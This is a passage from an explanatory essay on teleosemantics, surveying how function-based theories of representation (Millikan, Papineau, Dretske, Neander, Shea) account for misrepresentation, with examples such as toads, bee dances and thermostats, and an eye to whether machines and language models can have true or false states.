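# Can machines have representations that are true or false? What teleosemantics says about thermostats, simple machines and language models

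## What problem is teleosemantics meant to solve?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how one thing can represent another. They hold that a state represents something because it has a function, in roughly the sense that the heart has the function of pumping blood, and that a representation can be false because things with functions sometimes fail to perform them. Philosophers developed the idea in the 1980s, mostly to explain how living tissue could have beliefs and perceptions about the world outside it, and machines were a side issue. Whether the theory extends to machines depends on what it was meant to explain.

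### Representations and truth conditions

A representation is a state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Beliefs, perceptions, sentences, maps and diagrams are all representations. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau (2016) argues that they all have truth conditions, which divide the ways the world might be into those that would make the representation true and those that would not. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" is true if he did and false if he did not, and the same goes for the corresponding thought. Calling a map or a glimpse of a tree "true" sounds odd, so the wider term "correctness condition" is useful for maps, perceptions and signals.

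A sentence's truth condition can differ from the fact that determines whether it is true. Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) gives an example. Suppose that Tom is Swiss. The sentence "Tom is Armenian" is then false, and Tom's being Swiss is the fact that makes it false. But its truth condition is Tom's being Armenian, a state of affairs that does not exist. In general, a representation misrepresents when it is false or inaccurate but still has its content. If the content changed to fit the facts, the sentence could not be false.

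Every representation also has a vehicle, the physical item that carries the content. The vehicle of a spoken sentence is a pattern of sound waves, that of a written sentence is marks on paper, and that of a thought is presumably some arrangement of neurons. When someone thinks today that England won the World Cup in 1966, the pattern of neurons is in their skull now, but the match took place decades ago. Papineau asks what enables such an ordinary physical arrangement to represent a state of affairs so distant from it.

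False representations make the puzzle harder. Most physical relations require both of the related things to exist. A stone cannot lie next to a wall that does not exist, and an event cannot be the effect of something that never happened. Yet "Tom is Armenian" is about Tom's being Armenian even if he is not. A physical description of the vehicle, such as a pattern of neurons, can include its temperature, voltage and rate of firing, but it has no obvious place for the word "false".

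The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two things to explain: why a state has any content at all, and why it has that content rather than another. Most of the debate has been about the second. For machines, the first matters at least as much, since it is disputed whether a thermostat or a network has any content.

### Why correlation is not enough

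One old answer, that a representation resembles what it represents, fails for two reasons. First, if a portrait resembles its sitter, then the sitter also resembles the portrait, but the sitter is not a picture of the portrait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* takes a second objection from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one standing in front of the camera.

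Causation might explain how one thing can mean another. In an everyday sense, smoke means fire, the rings in a stump mean the age of the tree, and a child's spots mean measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it needs no interpreter. It also cannot be false, because if Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense, she has measles. But someone can say "Colleen currently has measles" when she is well, and the sentence keeps its full meaning. Beliefs are like the sentence, so a theory that builds belief out of natural meaning has to explain how beliefs can be false.

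Fred Dretske, who did most to develop the causal approach, defined natural meaning precisely and called it indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the definition, an event of type R indicates a condition C if C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one, provided that certain background conditions hold. Suppose a state in somebody's brain seems to mean "horse", and in one year it fires ninety-five times at a horse and five times at a cow seen across a field at night (the numbers are invented). Given the state, the probability of a horse is 0.95, and the probability of a horse or a cow at night is 1. So, unless the background conditions exclude the dark, the state indicates "a horse or a cow at night" rather than "a horse", and it was just as correct on the five occasions when the person seemed to mistake a cow for a horse as on the other ninety-five.

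This is called the disjunction problem, after the term for a claim of the form "A or B". Fodor argued that if a theory takes a symbol to mean whatever it correlates with best, then adding the cause of an apparent error to the symbol's content improves the correlation, and the error disappears. Paul Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, draws the same conclusion from the example of a deceptively horsey cow that triggers a symbol meaning "horse". A purely causal theory has to read the symbol as "cow or horse", which is true of the cow. A dose of LSD, a well-placed electrode or a train of thought containing no mistake might also trigger the same state, and each would have to be added to the disjunction.

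Causal theorists anticipated this problem, but each of their repairs relies on something other than causation. In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state gets its content from the correlation set up during training, when a teacher makes sure the learner meets good, clear examples. If anything else triggers the state later, that is an error. Fodor replied that nobody can say on principle when training ends, and that the proposal leaves no room for false innate information. His main objection was that it ignores what would have happened in other circumstances. If the learner mistakes a cow at night for a horse after training, it would have made the same mistake during training had it met one. So even during training the state was tied to "horse or cow at night". One could answer that the teacher would have corrected that response, but then the content depends on which responses the teacher meant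 to reward. The teacher's intentions also have content, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

The other repair says that the state means whatever causes it under normal conditions, such as when the light is good, the animal is close and the perceiver is not drugged. The difficulty is to say which conditions are normal without already assuming what the state means. Fodor compares a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The length of the column in a thermometer varies with the air temperature as long as there is a vacuum in the tube, and if the vacuum is lost, the reading is wrong. The coin's diameter also varies with the air temperature if his body temperature stays fixed, but it varies just as well with his body temperature if the air temperature stays fixed. Nothing about the coin determines which temperature it records and which one interferes with the record. There is no such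 doubt about the thermometer, because a thermometer is for measuring air temperature.

### The answer in outline

Teleosemantics explains that "for" in terms of function (the Greek *telos* means an end or purpose). A thing can have a function that it isn't performing, or even can't perform. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if the damage stops it from secreting any. Correlation alone doesn't allow for this kind of failure, because it doesn't determine what a state is supposed to correlate with. If the brain state in the example has the function of standing for horses, it can still have that function when a cow sets it off at night, and it is then wrong. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Ruth Millikan (1995) says that a theory of representation must above all explain how misrepresentation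 can occur, and she thinks the explanation should come from a more general account of malfunction.

Papineau illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes them run into the trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Suppose that clouds and low-flying aircraft often set off the eagle call. A pure correlation theory would then imply that the call means "eagle or cloud or aircraft". On Papineau's account, it means that there is an eagle, because its biological function is to make monkeys look up when that response suits the circumstances, and looking up is suited to eagles. A call set off by a cloud is therefore false. Teleosemanticists disagree about how to get from a function to one definite truth condition, and some would consider what triggers the call as well as how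 listeners respond to it.

Phrases like "supposed to" and "wrong" can suggest that the monkey has broken a rule, but the theory does not require this. Its norms are descriptive. Whether a gland meets a standard is a matter of fact, and it does not follow that the gland, or anyone else, has a duty or a reason to do anything. Teleosemanticists claim the same for truth and falsity at this level.

Boghossian thought the teleological solution hopeless and gave three reasons, partly following Fodor. First, evolution may sometimes favour mechanisms that hide the truth. Second, facts about function are indeterminate exactly where solving the disjunction problem requires them to be determinate. Third, thoughts often cause other thoughts, so thinking about horses may lead someone to think about cows when no cow is present and nothing is malfunctioning. The third objection works against any theory on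 which a state means whatever causes it when everything is working properly. It is weaker against Papineau's theory, on which content depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. The second objection is harder to answer, and it became the main technical dispute about teleosemantics, known as the indeterminacy problem.

Stampe's 1977 paper started the modern causal theories and already mentioned functions as a way to pick out the right causes. Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* followed in 1981. In 1984 Millikan published *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, which built a general theory of functions and applied it to thought and language, and Papineau published a first version of his own view. In 1986 Dretske adopted functions too, adding them to his notion of indication. In Stephen Stich's summary of Dretske's position, a state represents something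 if it indicates that thing and has the function of indicating it.

Fodor's 1984 paper gave the disjunction problem its classic statement. It also concluded that only a strong notion of purpose could justify treating a stray firing as a misrepresentation, so Papineau lists it among the founding works of teleosemantics. By 1987 Fodor had rejected this approach and proposed a theory that didn't rely on functions. On this theory, a state means "horse" if cows set it off only because horses do, while horses would still set it off even if cows didn't. Boghossian argues that the same objections defeat both this proposal and the theories Fodor had rejected.

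### Original and derived content

Many symbols mean what they do because people use them that way. For example, "%" means per cent, and a red octagon at a junction means "stop". Content that a thing gets from its makers or users is called derived content. Original content is content that a state has without anyone interpreting it.

Not all content can be derived from other content. English speakers give "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" its meaning by associating it with the thought that Elvis once visited Paris. If that thought got its content because the thinker interpreted it with a further thought, the further thought would need content too, and so on without end. Papineau concludes that some states must have content in their own right, and he proposes functions as the way to stop the regress. A monkey that looks up when it hears the eagle call interprets the call, in a sense, by doing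 something suited to eagles. It does not need another thought with the content "eagle" to do this.

The functions that the theory uses to explain original content therefore cannot themselves depend on anybody's intentions, beliefs or plans, or the explanation would be circular. Biological functions appear to meet this condition, since natural selection involves no plans. It is less clear that the functions of artefacts do. A voltmeter that reads zero because its terminals are corroded is plainly wrong about the voltage, and we can say so because we know what voltmeters are for. But Fodor wrote that, for artefacts, being for something is "surely a matter of being intended for something". If he is right, the voltmeter's reading is an error only because its designers intended it to measure voltage, and the errors of any other machine whose functions come entirely from its designers depend on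 their intentions in the same way.

Papineau holds that a state can have original content, and so represent in the fullest sense, without being conscious. Many philosophers have thought that only conscious states can do this. On their view, to see a tree is to be in a state whose conscious character already presents a tree. Papineau accepts that conscious states represent, but denies that they do so because they are conscious. One of his examples is the mechanisms in the visual system that detect edges. Such a mechanism's state represents an edge because later stages of the system, which construct whole objects, treat its output in ways suited to edges. The mechanism does not understand what an edge is, and it has no mind of its own. Anyone who thinks that representation requires consciousness will reject this account, for brains as much as for computers. But if we accept it, we can ask whether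 a machine's state is true or false without first settling whether the machine thinks or feels anything.

Asking this about a machine requires separating four things that people often run together when they say what a device is "for": what it does, including its side effects and breakdowns; what its maker intended; what it was selected for, meaning the past effect that explains why things of its kind still exist; and what it is supposed to do, the standard by which a failure counts as a failure. Suppose a factory designs a voltmeter to measure voltage, but the model stays in production for thirty years only because its dial glows in the dark and electricians like that in cellars. One of these meters has corroded terminals and shows zero across a live battery. Its designers intended it to give a correct reading, but the model stayed on the market because of the glow. Most people would readily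 say that the meter is supposed to show the voltage, as its designers intended. A heart has no designer, and teleosemanticists say that selection determines what it is supposed to do. A trained neural network is shaped both by people with intentions and by a process that kept some of its states and discarded others, and what the people intended may differ from what the process selected for.

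## What does it mean for a thing to be supposed to do something?

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but we would still say that hearts are for pumping. A theory of function has to explain the difference, and if it is also to explain original content, it has to do so without appealing to anyone's plans.

### Why there are hearts

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there (as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, 1996). Pumping and noise both result from hearts' being there, but hearts are there because they pump, not because they make a noise, so their function is to pump.

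Wright's "because" is puzzling, since an effect comes after its cause. The philosopher Justin Garson discusses zebra stripes, which on the leading theory have the function of deterring biting flies. A zebra can't have stripes because of the flies they deter today. But stripes also deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, which is why there are striped zebras now. Wright refused to reduce his "because" to a claim about the past. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that he therefore doesn't explain how what hearts do now could cause hearts to be here now.

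Millikan and Karen Neander's selected-effect theory explains function through an ordinary causal history. Some ancestral animals had hearts that pumped blood better than others did, and these animals left more offspring, who inherited the genes for such hearts. Pumping is the heart's function because hearts are common today partly as a result of earlier hearts pumping. Earlier hearts also made a noise, but that isn't their function, since a silent heart that pumped equally well would have spread just as far. Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the effect contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in getting copies of their genes into later generations) and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part.

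A heart can have the function of pumping even if it is unable to pump. Suppose a child is born with a heart so malformed that it has never moved any blood. Its function is still to pump, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which also depends entirely on a thing's history. Whether the heart can perform its function depends instead on its present condition. Success doesn't have to be common either. Millikan notes that mating displays are still mating displays even if most of them fail to attract a mate.

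On Millikan's theory, the malformed organ is a heart because it was copied from earlier hearts, even if the copying went wrong. She argues that resemblance is not enough, since a piece of driftwood shaped exactly like an oar is not an oar. Paul Davies objected in 2001 that selected-effect theories rule out malfunction. If they sort traits into kinds by function, he argued, then a thing that lacks the relevant capacity does not belong to the kind, and so cannot be a defective member of it. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, accepts that historical theories need adjusting and proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind. One concerns structure, so a heart can qualify partly by how it is built.

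The selection that gives a trait its function also has to be fairly recent, as Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths argue. The forelimbs of a penguin's distant ancestors spread because they were good for flying, but the penguin's flippers are not for flying.

Critics often point out that William Harvey identified the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, rather than analysing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". People could recognise water long before they knew its composition. Neander does defend the definition as a conceptual analysis, but only of the concept that modern biologists use.

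A harder case is an exact copy of you, formed by chance from scattered molecules. Its apparent heart moves blood just as yours does, but Millikan has to say that this is not its function, because it has no history. She accepts this, and compares the copy to fool's gold. She argues that in the real world nothing nearly as complex has ever existed without the right kind of history. Complex organisation is therefore excellent evidence that a thing has a function, though it is not what gives the thing that function. Readers who think the copy's heart is obviously for pumping will want a theory based only on present facts, and will then have to explain malfunction in some other way.

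### New things with old functions

Selection can only favour what has already occurred, which seems to leave new things without functions. Millikan responds by distinguishing two ways of having a proper function, her term for a function that a thing can fail to perform. A thing has a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier things and exists because they had a certain effect. Hearts are the standard example. A thing has a derived proper function if whatever produced it has a proper function and normally performs that function by producing things like it.

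Her example is the chameleon. Roloff discusses it in detail in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* and warns that colour change in chameleons may also, or instead, serve for social signalling. Suppose it is for camouflage, and a chameleon walks onto a purple and yellow checked blanket and turns purple and yellow in checks. No chameleon has ever had this pattern before, so it cannot have helped any ancestor survive.

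But the mechanism that rearranges the skin's pigment has a long history of selection. Its direct function is to produce a relation, a match between the skin and whatever the animal is sitting on. Given this particular blanket, it is supposed to produce purple and yellow checks. Millikan calls this an adapted function. The mechanism hides the chameleon from predators by producing a matching pattern, so the pattern has the derived proper function of hiding the chameleon, although it is completely new. If the mechanism also did something useful that did not depend on the pattern, the pattern would not get that function.

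Now suppose the chameleon turns purple and green, and a hawk sees it. The purple and green pattern was also supposed to hide the chameleon, and it failed. Millikan allows this as long as the pattern came about in roughly the way such patterns normally do. She doesn't define how roughly, which is a weak spot. But some leeway is necessary because beliefs, on her theory, are also products of mechanisms with relational functions, and if a belief had to come about in exactly the normal way, no belief could be false.

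Garson doubts that derived functions extend to thoughts about things like microwave ovens, which played no part in human evolution. Roloff answers that the mechanisms by which people form concepts may have a very flexible relational function, such as forming a concept of whatever the person has just come across. Someone who comes across a microwave oven would then acquire a concept whose derived function is to collect information about microwave ovens. This seems a good answer if such mechanisms exist, which is an empirical question. Roloff also says that the answer is limited, because a product has no function if its producer has none.

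### Other theories of function

In *Functional analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins argued that functions explain what a system can do, not why its parts are there. On his account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, such as the heart's contribution to an animal's capacity to deliver oxygen to its tissues. Philosophers call these causal-role functions. They apply to engines as well as animals, and we can identify them without knowing a thing's history, which helps when studying a fossil or an unfamiliar machine.

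Many things that seem to have no purpose also have causal roles. Millikan's example is clouds, which have the causal role of producing rain in the water cycle. And if functions are causal roles, nothing can malfunction, because a thing has a causal role only if it can perform it. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may be unable to circulate enough blood to keep an animal alive. On Cummins's account, such a heart lacks the function of doing so, and he accepts this result. Some who share his approach, including Davies, hold that biologists do not need a notion of malfunction anyway. Others say that a part malfunctions when it works in a statistically unusual way, but then a failed mating display would count as normal wherever most displays fail.

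Organisational accounts start from the fact that living things maintain themselves. A heart keeps an animal alive by circulating oxygen and nutrients, and the heart depends on the living animal in turn, because its own cells need oxygen. A part has a function if it helps maintain a system on which its own existence depends. The noise a heart makes does not help in this way, so making noise is not one of its functions. The definition does not involve selection, so your accidental double's heart would have a function as soon as it began to circulate blood.

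Versions of these accounts differ on malfunction. If only a part's present contribution counts, a heart that has stopped has no function, so it cannot be malfunctioning. Backward-looking versions count past contributions, so a heart that pumped until this morning can be failing now. But it is still hard to see how they could call the child's heart that never pumped defective without referring to what other hearts do or did. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that the organisational account is historical. A sperm cell does not help to maintain the father, so the self-maintaining system has to span several generations, which gives the account the same structure as Wright's.

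García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, defend a related view on which functions are the work an organism does to hold off its own decay. They grant that selected-effect theories can explain why we attribute standards to traits. But they object that natural selection is only a filter, which passes or blocks traits that organisms have already produced by their own work. Knowing only that a trait passed the filter doesn't tell us whether it benefits the organism now. That is true, but a selected-effect theorist can reply that function is different from benefit, and that a theory of misrepresentation needs function.

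Garson's own theory, the generalised selected effects theory, still bases function on history but doesn't require reproduction. On this theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused it to reproduce more, or last longer, than its rivals in a population. Neurons don't reproduce, for example, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Similarly, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a soft one, and so keep crying that way. Malfunction is still possible, since a neural connection that survived because of what it did may later stop doing it.

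But rocks on a beach also last longer if they are hard, and nobody thinks that a rock malfunctions when it wears away. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because one rock wearing away does not affect the others. Critics then described rocks that do affect one another, in a rock tumbler (Brandon Conley) or crashing down a mountain (Peter Schulte). Garson accepts that he must substantially revise his theory in response to Schulte's criticism. Conley would go back to requiring reproduction, and let derived functions cover neurons. But requiring reproduction does not exclude all the odd cases. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, and a crystal that fails to split in two is not defective.

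The choice between these theories matters for machines because the internal states of a neural network do not have offspring. If those states have functions, they must get them by retention or from whatever produced them. Whether training is selection in the relevant sense is a separate question.

### What artefacts are for

An alternative for artefacts is Fodor's view that a thing is for whatever its maker intended. The maker's intention and the history of use can differ, as with the voltmeter that sold because its dial glowed, and then what counts as a defect depends on which of them determines the artefact's function.

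Pipe cleaners are tufted wires that people use to clean tobacco pipes and children bend into toys. Imagine a manufacturer that designs and tests its pipe cleaners only for pipes. Nearly all of its customers are primary schools, and it would have closed years ago without them. One week it makes a batch that bends well but doesn't absorb tar, and the next week it makes a batch that absorbs tar but snaps when bent.

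If the maker's intention determines what the pipe cleaners are supposed to do, the first batch is defective and the second is fine. If their history of use and reproduction determines it, the first batch is fine and the second is defective, since the factory keeps copying its earlier pipe cleaners only because those were good for making spiders.

Only the maker's intention seems able to explain the function of the first item of a new kind. Millikan says that a can opener built on a totally new principle may still be a can opener even if it doesn't work, and such a thing has no successful predecessors. But an account of original content cannot rest on intentions it leaves unexplained. The history of use looks better in this respect, although it includes teachers' wishes, which are why the schools buy the pipe cleaners. Garson holds that a selection process can involve thoughts without the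 function consisting in what anybody now thinks. That removes the dependence on present intentions, but it is less clear that it removes all the circularity, since a full explanation of why this product survived still mentions what the teachers wanted.

Millikan's theory allows both answers. She holds that an intention has a proper function, which is to bring about what is intended. A designer's intention to make something for cleaning pipes does this by producing an object, much as the pigment mechanism hides the chameleon by producing a pattern, so the object has the derived function of cleaning pipes. Later copies can also acquire a direct function from what kept the product in production. According to Garson, Millikan accepts that direct and derived functions can conflict, for example when someone uses a familiar phrase sarcastically. The imaginary pipe cleaners would then have two functions,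 and each of the two batches would fail at one of them, so a batch is defective only with respect to a particular function.

This depends on Millikan's claim that intentions owe their purposes to selection, as hearts do. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) disputes the claim. It grants that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them may well have proper functions, but denies that an intention is purposeful only because of those functions. If that is right, designers can give things purposes that a history of selection does not explain, and teleosemantics cannot use these purposes to explain original content without further argument. A thermostat makes it easier to discuss whether a machine's content would then derive only from its makers.

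### What kind of standard is this?

Teleosemanticists use "supposed to" descriptively, to say what a thing's function is, rather than to make a forecast ("it's supposed to rain") or state a duty ("you're supposed to pay before you leave"). Garson calls functions normative only in the sense that a thing with a function can fail to perform it. For example, the function of the hooks on a tapeworm's head is to hold on to the gut. If a drug makes them let go, they have failed to do what they are supposed to do, but this failure gives no one a reason to reattach them.

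A thing can fail to do what it is supposed to do without being faulty. Roloff distinguishes a broken coffee machine from one that has no coffee in it. Both are supposed to make coffee and fail to, but only the broken one is malfunctioning.

Some philosophers will say that even this is too much. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes a function as something that an item in some sense ought to perform, and failure to perform it as a kind of error, but a causal history contains nothing that ought to happen and no errors. We can say that earlier hearts pumped, that the animals with them left more offspring, and that this heart does not pump, all without using the word "error". The rocks and the clay crystals strengthen the objection. They too have histories in which some things lasted or multiplied because of their properties, yet nobody is tempted to say that they have a standard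 to meet.

Pierrick Bourrat responds to the rocks by letting them have functions and treating them as an uninteresting case. Garson is unwilling to do this, because he thinks a definition of function should fit what biologists call functions, and they do not attribute proper functions to rocks. But he would agree that the standard involves very little. Saying that a heart is failing means only that it belongs to a kind of thing that persists because of a certain effect, and that this heart is not having that effect. A critic may object that we could just as well compare a heart with the noise its ancestors made and call every quiet heart a failure. The selected-effect theorist has a reason to choose pumping, which is that pumping, unlike noise, explains why there are hearts.

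Millikan also argues that the alternatives themselves depend on history. If we define what a mouse's escape behaviour is for by what the mouse is disposed to do under normal conditions, we have to say which conditions are normal. They cannot be the conditions under which the mouse behaves properly, because that would make the definition circular. Nor can they be the average conditions for mice. If someone threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and under "normal" conditions Amos would mainly be disposed to explode. Millikan concludes that normal conditions have to be something like those in which earlier mice's dispositions actually helped them survive. This suggests that anyone who finds a standard in present dispositions has relied on history without saying so, although it does not prove that history yields a standard.

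The objection is right that none of this produces an "ought". If a standard must have authority over somebody, a history of selection does not provide one. But teleosemantics needs only a fact about what a state is for that stays the same when the state fails, and a history of selection provides such a fact, at least for hearts. Someone who thinks that truth is, in part, what we ought to believe will have to find the "ought" somewhere else.

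## How does a function give a state a truth condition?

A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it isn't false, because hearts have no truth conditions. A function only gives a thing a standard of success. To get from there to truth, a theory has to explain why some things with functions have truth conditions and hearts don't, and which condition each of them has. (Some critics deny that a failure of function could ever amount to falsehood, whatever else a theory adds.)

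Something can depend on conditions in the world to work without representing them. A heart can't circulate blood without oxygen and intact vessels, but its beating doesn't represent them. Representations, roughly, let behaviour vary with circumstances. A toad, for example, has to aim its tongue differently depending on where an insect is. Some state inside the toad changes with the insect's position and guides the tongue. Teleosemanticists look for truth conditions in states like this, which one mechanism produces and another uses, but they disagree about which feature of the situation such a state represents.

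Most of the literature discusses frogs, but toads hunt in much the same way. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, breaks an idealised version of the hunt into steps. A dark speck crosses the animal's field of vision and projects an image on its retina. The nervous system produces a signal whose physical features vary with the position and speed of the image. The signal makes the animal turn its head and shoot out its tongue, which hits the speck. The animal swallows the speck, which is an insect, and the food makes the animal more likely to survive and breed. But a toad will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it, and whether the signal is false in that case depends on what the signal means.

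### Starting from the use of the signal

Millikan starts from the consumer, the mechanism that uses the signal. In the toad, the visual system produces the signal, and the consumer is the motor mechanisms that turn the head and fire the tongue. These mechanisms exist because snapping fed earlier toads, so their function is to get food. To find the signal's content, Millikan looks at the occasions when snapping did feed toads, however rare, and asks how the signal had to correspond to the world for the snapping to work. There had to be food where the tongue went. So the signal means something like "there is food there now", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

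On this theory, the toad represents something its eyes can't detect, since nothing in the visual system responds to nutritional value. Millikan thinks this is correct. If animals could represent only what triggers their senses, she asks, how could a tortoise represent that there was food in some direction?

Snapping helped earlier toads only if there was oxygen and gravity as well as food, but the signal surely doesn't mean that there is enough oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to exclude such conditions by counting only those specific to the signal, which rules out oxygen because it is there whether or not the signal occurs. A harder objection is that snapping helped only if the fly wasn't infected and no crow was nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing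 signals with that meaning only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. It isn't obvious that this works, because if nearly all the flies around a pond are healthy, a moving speck is almost as good a sign of healthy food as it is of food.

Papineau also looks at how the rest of the system uses a state, but his original theory started from desires. The content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. The truth condition of a belief is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it combines with. If a man wants food and a belief sends him to the fridge, it is the belief that there is food in the fridge, because if there is, going there will get him food.

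In practice he also has to be right about where the fridge is, so Papineau applies the formula to sets of beliefs and works out what one belief contributes by comparing the sets that contain it. Even if all the man's beliefs are true, the trip might fail for a reason he has no beliefs about. New desires are another difficulty. Someone may want to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, which neither selection nor learning has ever favoured. Papineau could answer that such a desire combines concepts that got their content from older desires and beliefs, but the details would need working out.

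Toads probably don't have desires. Papineau cites physiological research suggesting that separate channels of visual information guide a frog's snapping, its avoidance of obstacles and its leaps away from looming threats, with no central system that weighs goals. His 2016 account therefore uses a more general formula. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures B brings about E.

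For the toad, R is the signal and B is the snap, but there are several candidates for E. Snapping catches an insect, which fills the stomach, which puts nutrients into the blood, which helps the toad to breed. Depending on which we choose, the signal means "insect", "stomach filler", "nutrient source" or "reproduction enhancer". Papineau chooses by borrowing Neander's idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect that a component is supposed to have. The heart's specific function is to pump. It also helps to deliver oxygen, but if the lungs fail and no oxygen arrives, the heart has not malfunctioned. Similarly, if a toad catches an insect and can't digest it, its prey-catching system has still worked properly. So E is catching a flying insect, and the signal means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

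This differs from Millikan's answer, since not all food is insects and an insect may be inedible. It also isn't clear that Papineau's reasoning supports the answer "insects" in particular. He excludes specks of dirt because catching one brings no advantage, which seems to be a reason to say the system is for catching edible things of any kind.

### Starting from its causes

Dretske's theory, that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, starts from the producer. Dretske himself illustrated a difficulty with it, using marine bacteria that can't tolerate much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have made a mistake if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction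 of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, since the magnets indicate where there is little oxygen by indicating the direction of the field.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that only animals that can learn have states with determinate content. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearby stimuli that its state could represent instead. But requiring learning seems to deny content to innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement. Millikan made the more basic objection that indicating can't be a state's function. On the selected-effect theory, a thing's function is an effect it produces, but whether a state carries information depends on what caused the state.

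Neander avoids this objection by assigning the function to the visual system, which does something when it produces a signal in response to certain things. A sensory state R represents C if selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C. The system also has to respond to things closer to the senses, such as the image on the retina, so Neander adds that selection must have favoured the response to the image because it was a means of responding to C. Toads respond to retinal images in order to respond to specks, not the other way round, so the image is not the content.

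On this theory, the toad's signal means that there is something small, dark and moving. The visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and motion, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutritional value that no toad ever had. So the pellet makes the signal true. Misrepresentation can still happen in other ways. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, and its signal is then false.

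Neander's main argument for this content is that it fits the science of vision, according to which the brain represents the visible surfaces of things before it represents the properties that matter for survival. But her theory covers only sensory states. A thought about tomorrow is not caused by tomorrow, so it must get its content in some other way. The theory also faces difficulties within perception, since, as Ganson points out, visual cues to distance may be correlated with distance without being caused by it.

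Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu shows how much the two approaches can differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf about, while on Neander's it means that something is red. Pietroski finds Millikan's answer absurd, because the kimu would walk up to a red flag even if it were planted in a crowd of snorf.

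Papineau replies that Pietroski is imagining more than the story contains. If the kimu also used the state to find apples and avoid blood, redness might well be the condition that made all these activities succeed. But if the state only ever sends them uphill and away from snorf, "no snorf" is a less strange reading of it. This reply seems fair, and it implies that what a state represents can change when an animal finds new uses for it, even if the same things still trigger it.

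Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory combines use with information. He looks for systems that produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes just about qualifies, but one that responds only to temperature doesn't. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome, though Shea allows functions that come from design as well. The system must produce the outcome using internal states that stand in some useful relation to the world. The relation may be a correlation, like the one between the toad's signal and flies, or a correspondence in structure, as when the links between an animal's internal states match the paths between places and the animal uses them to choose a route.

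Snapping persisted in toads because it caught them something edible, so Shea's answer for the toad should be close to Millikan's and may face the same problem with infected flies. But Shea doesn't require a separate producer and consumer, so his theory can apply to a densely connected system in which every part both receives states and passes them on. Some critics object that his conditions are too easy to meet.

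### How a new signal can have a definite content

Vervet monkeys have a separate alarm call for each of three predators. A fourth call would have no content until the monkeys had evolved or learned a use for it. But honeybees can produce signals that no bee has produced before, and these have content immediately.

A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight, waggling along the middle stretch, called the waggle run. The angle between the waggle run and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, as seen from the hive, and the length of the run varies with the distance to the nectar. On Millikan's theory, these correspondences give the rule that a dance at angle θ, with a waggle run of length r, at hive l and time t, represents nectar at angle θ from the sun and at the distance that corresponds to r, both measured from l at t.

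Suppose many bees have danced at 39 degrees and at 41, but none at exactly 40, so no dance at 40 degrees has ever led a bee to food. Selection favoured the mechanisms that make and follow dances because they brought bees to nectar, and the rule that explains how they did so also covers 40 degrees. The first dance at 40 degrees therefore represents nectar 40 degrees from the sun, and it is false if the nectar is at 70 degrees. Like the chameleon's purple and yellow checks, the dance gets its function from a mechanism whose job is to produce a match.

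Sentences also follow this kind of rule. If we replace "Fred" with "Ginger" in a sentence about Fred, we get a sentence about Ginger, which we can understand without having heard it before. But structure alone doesn't provide a truth condition. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use for words, are also highly structured, but that doesn't settle whether their structure maps onto anything outside the text. The bees' rule gives content because it explains how bees found nectar.

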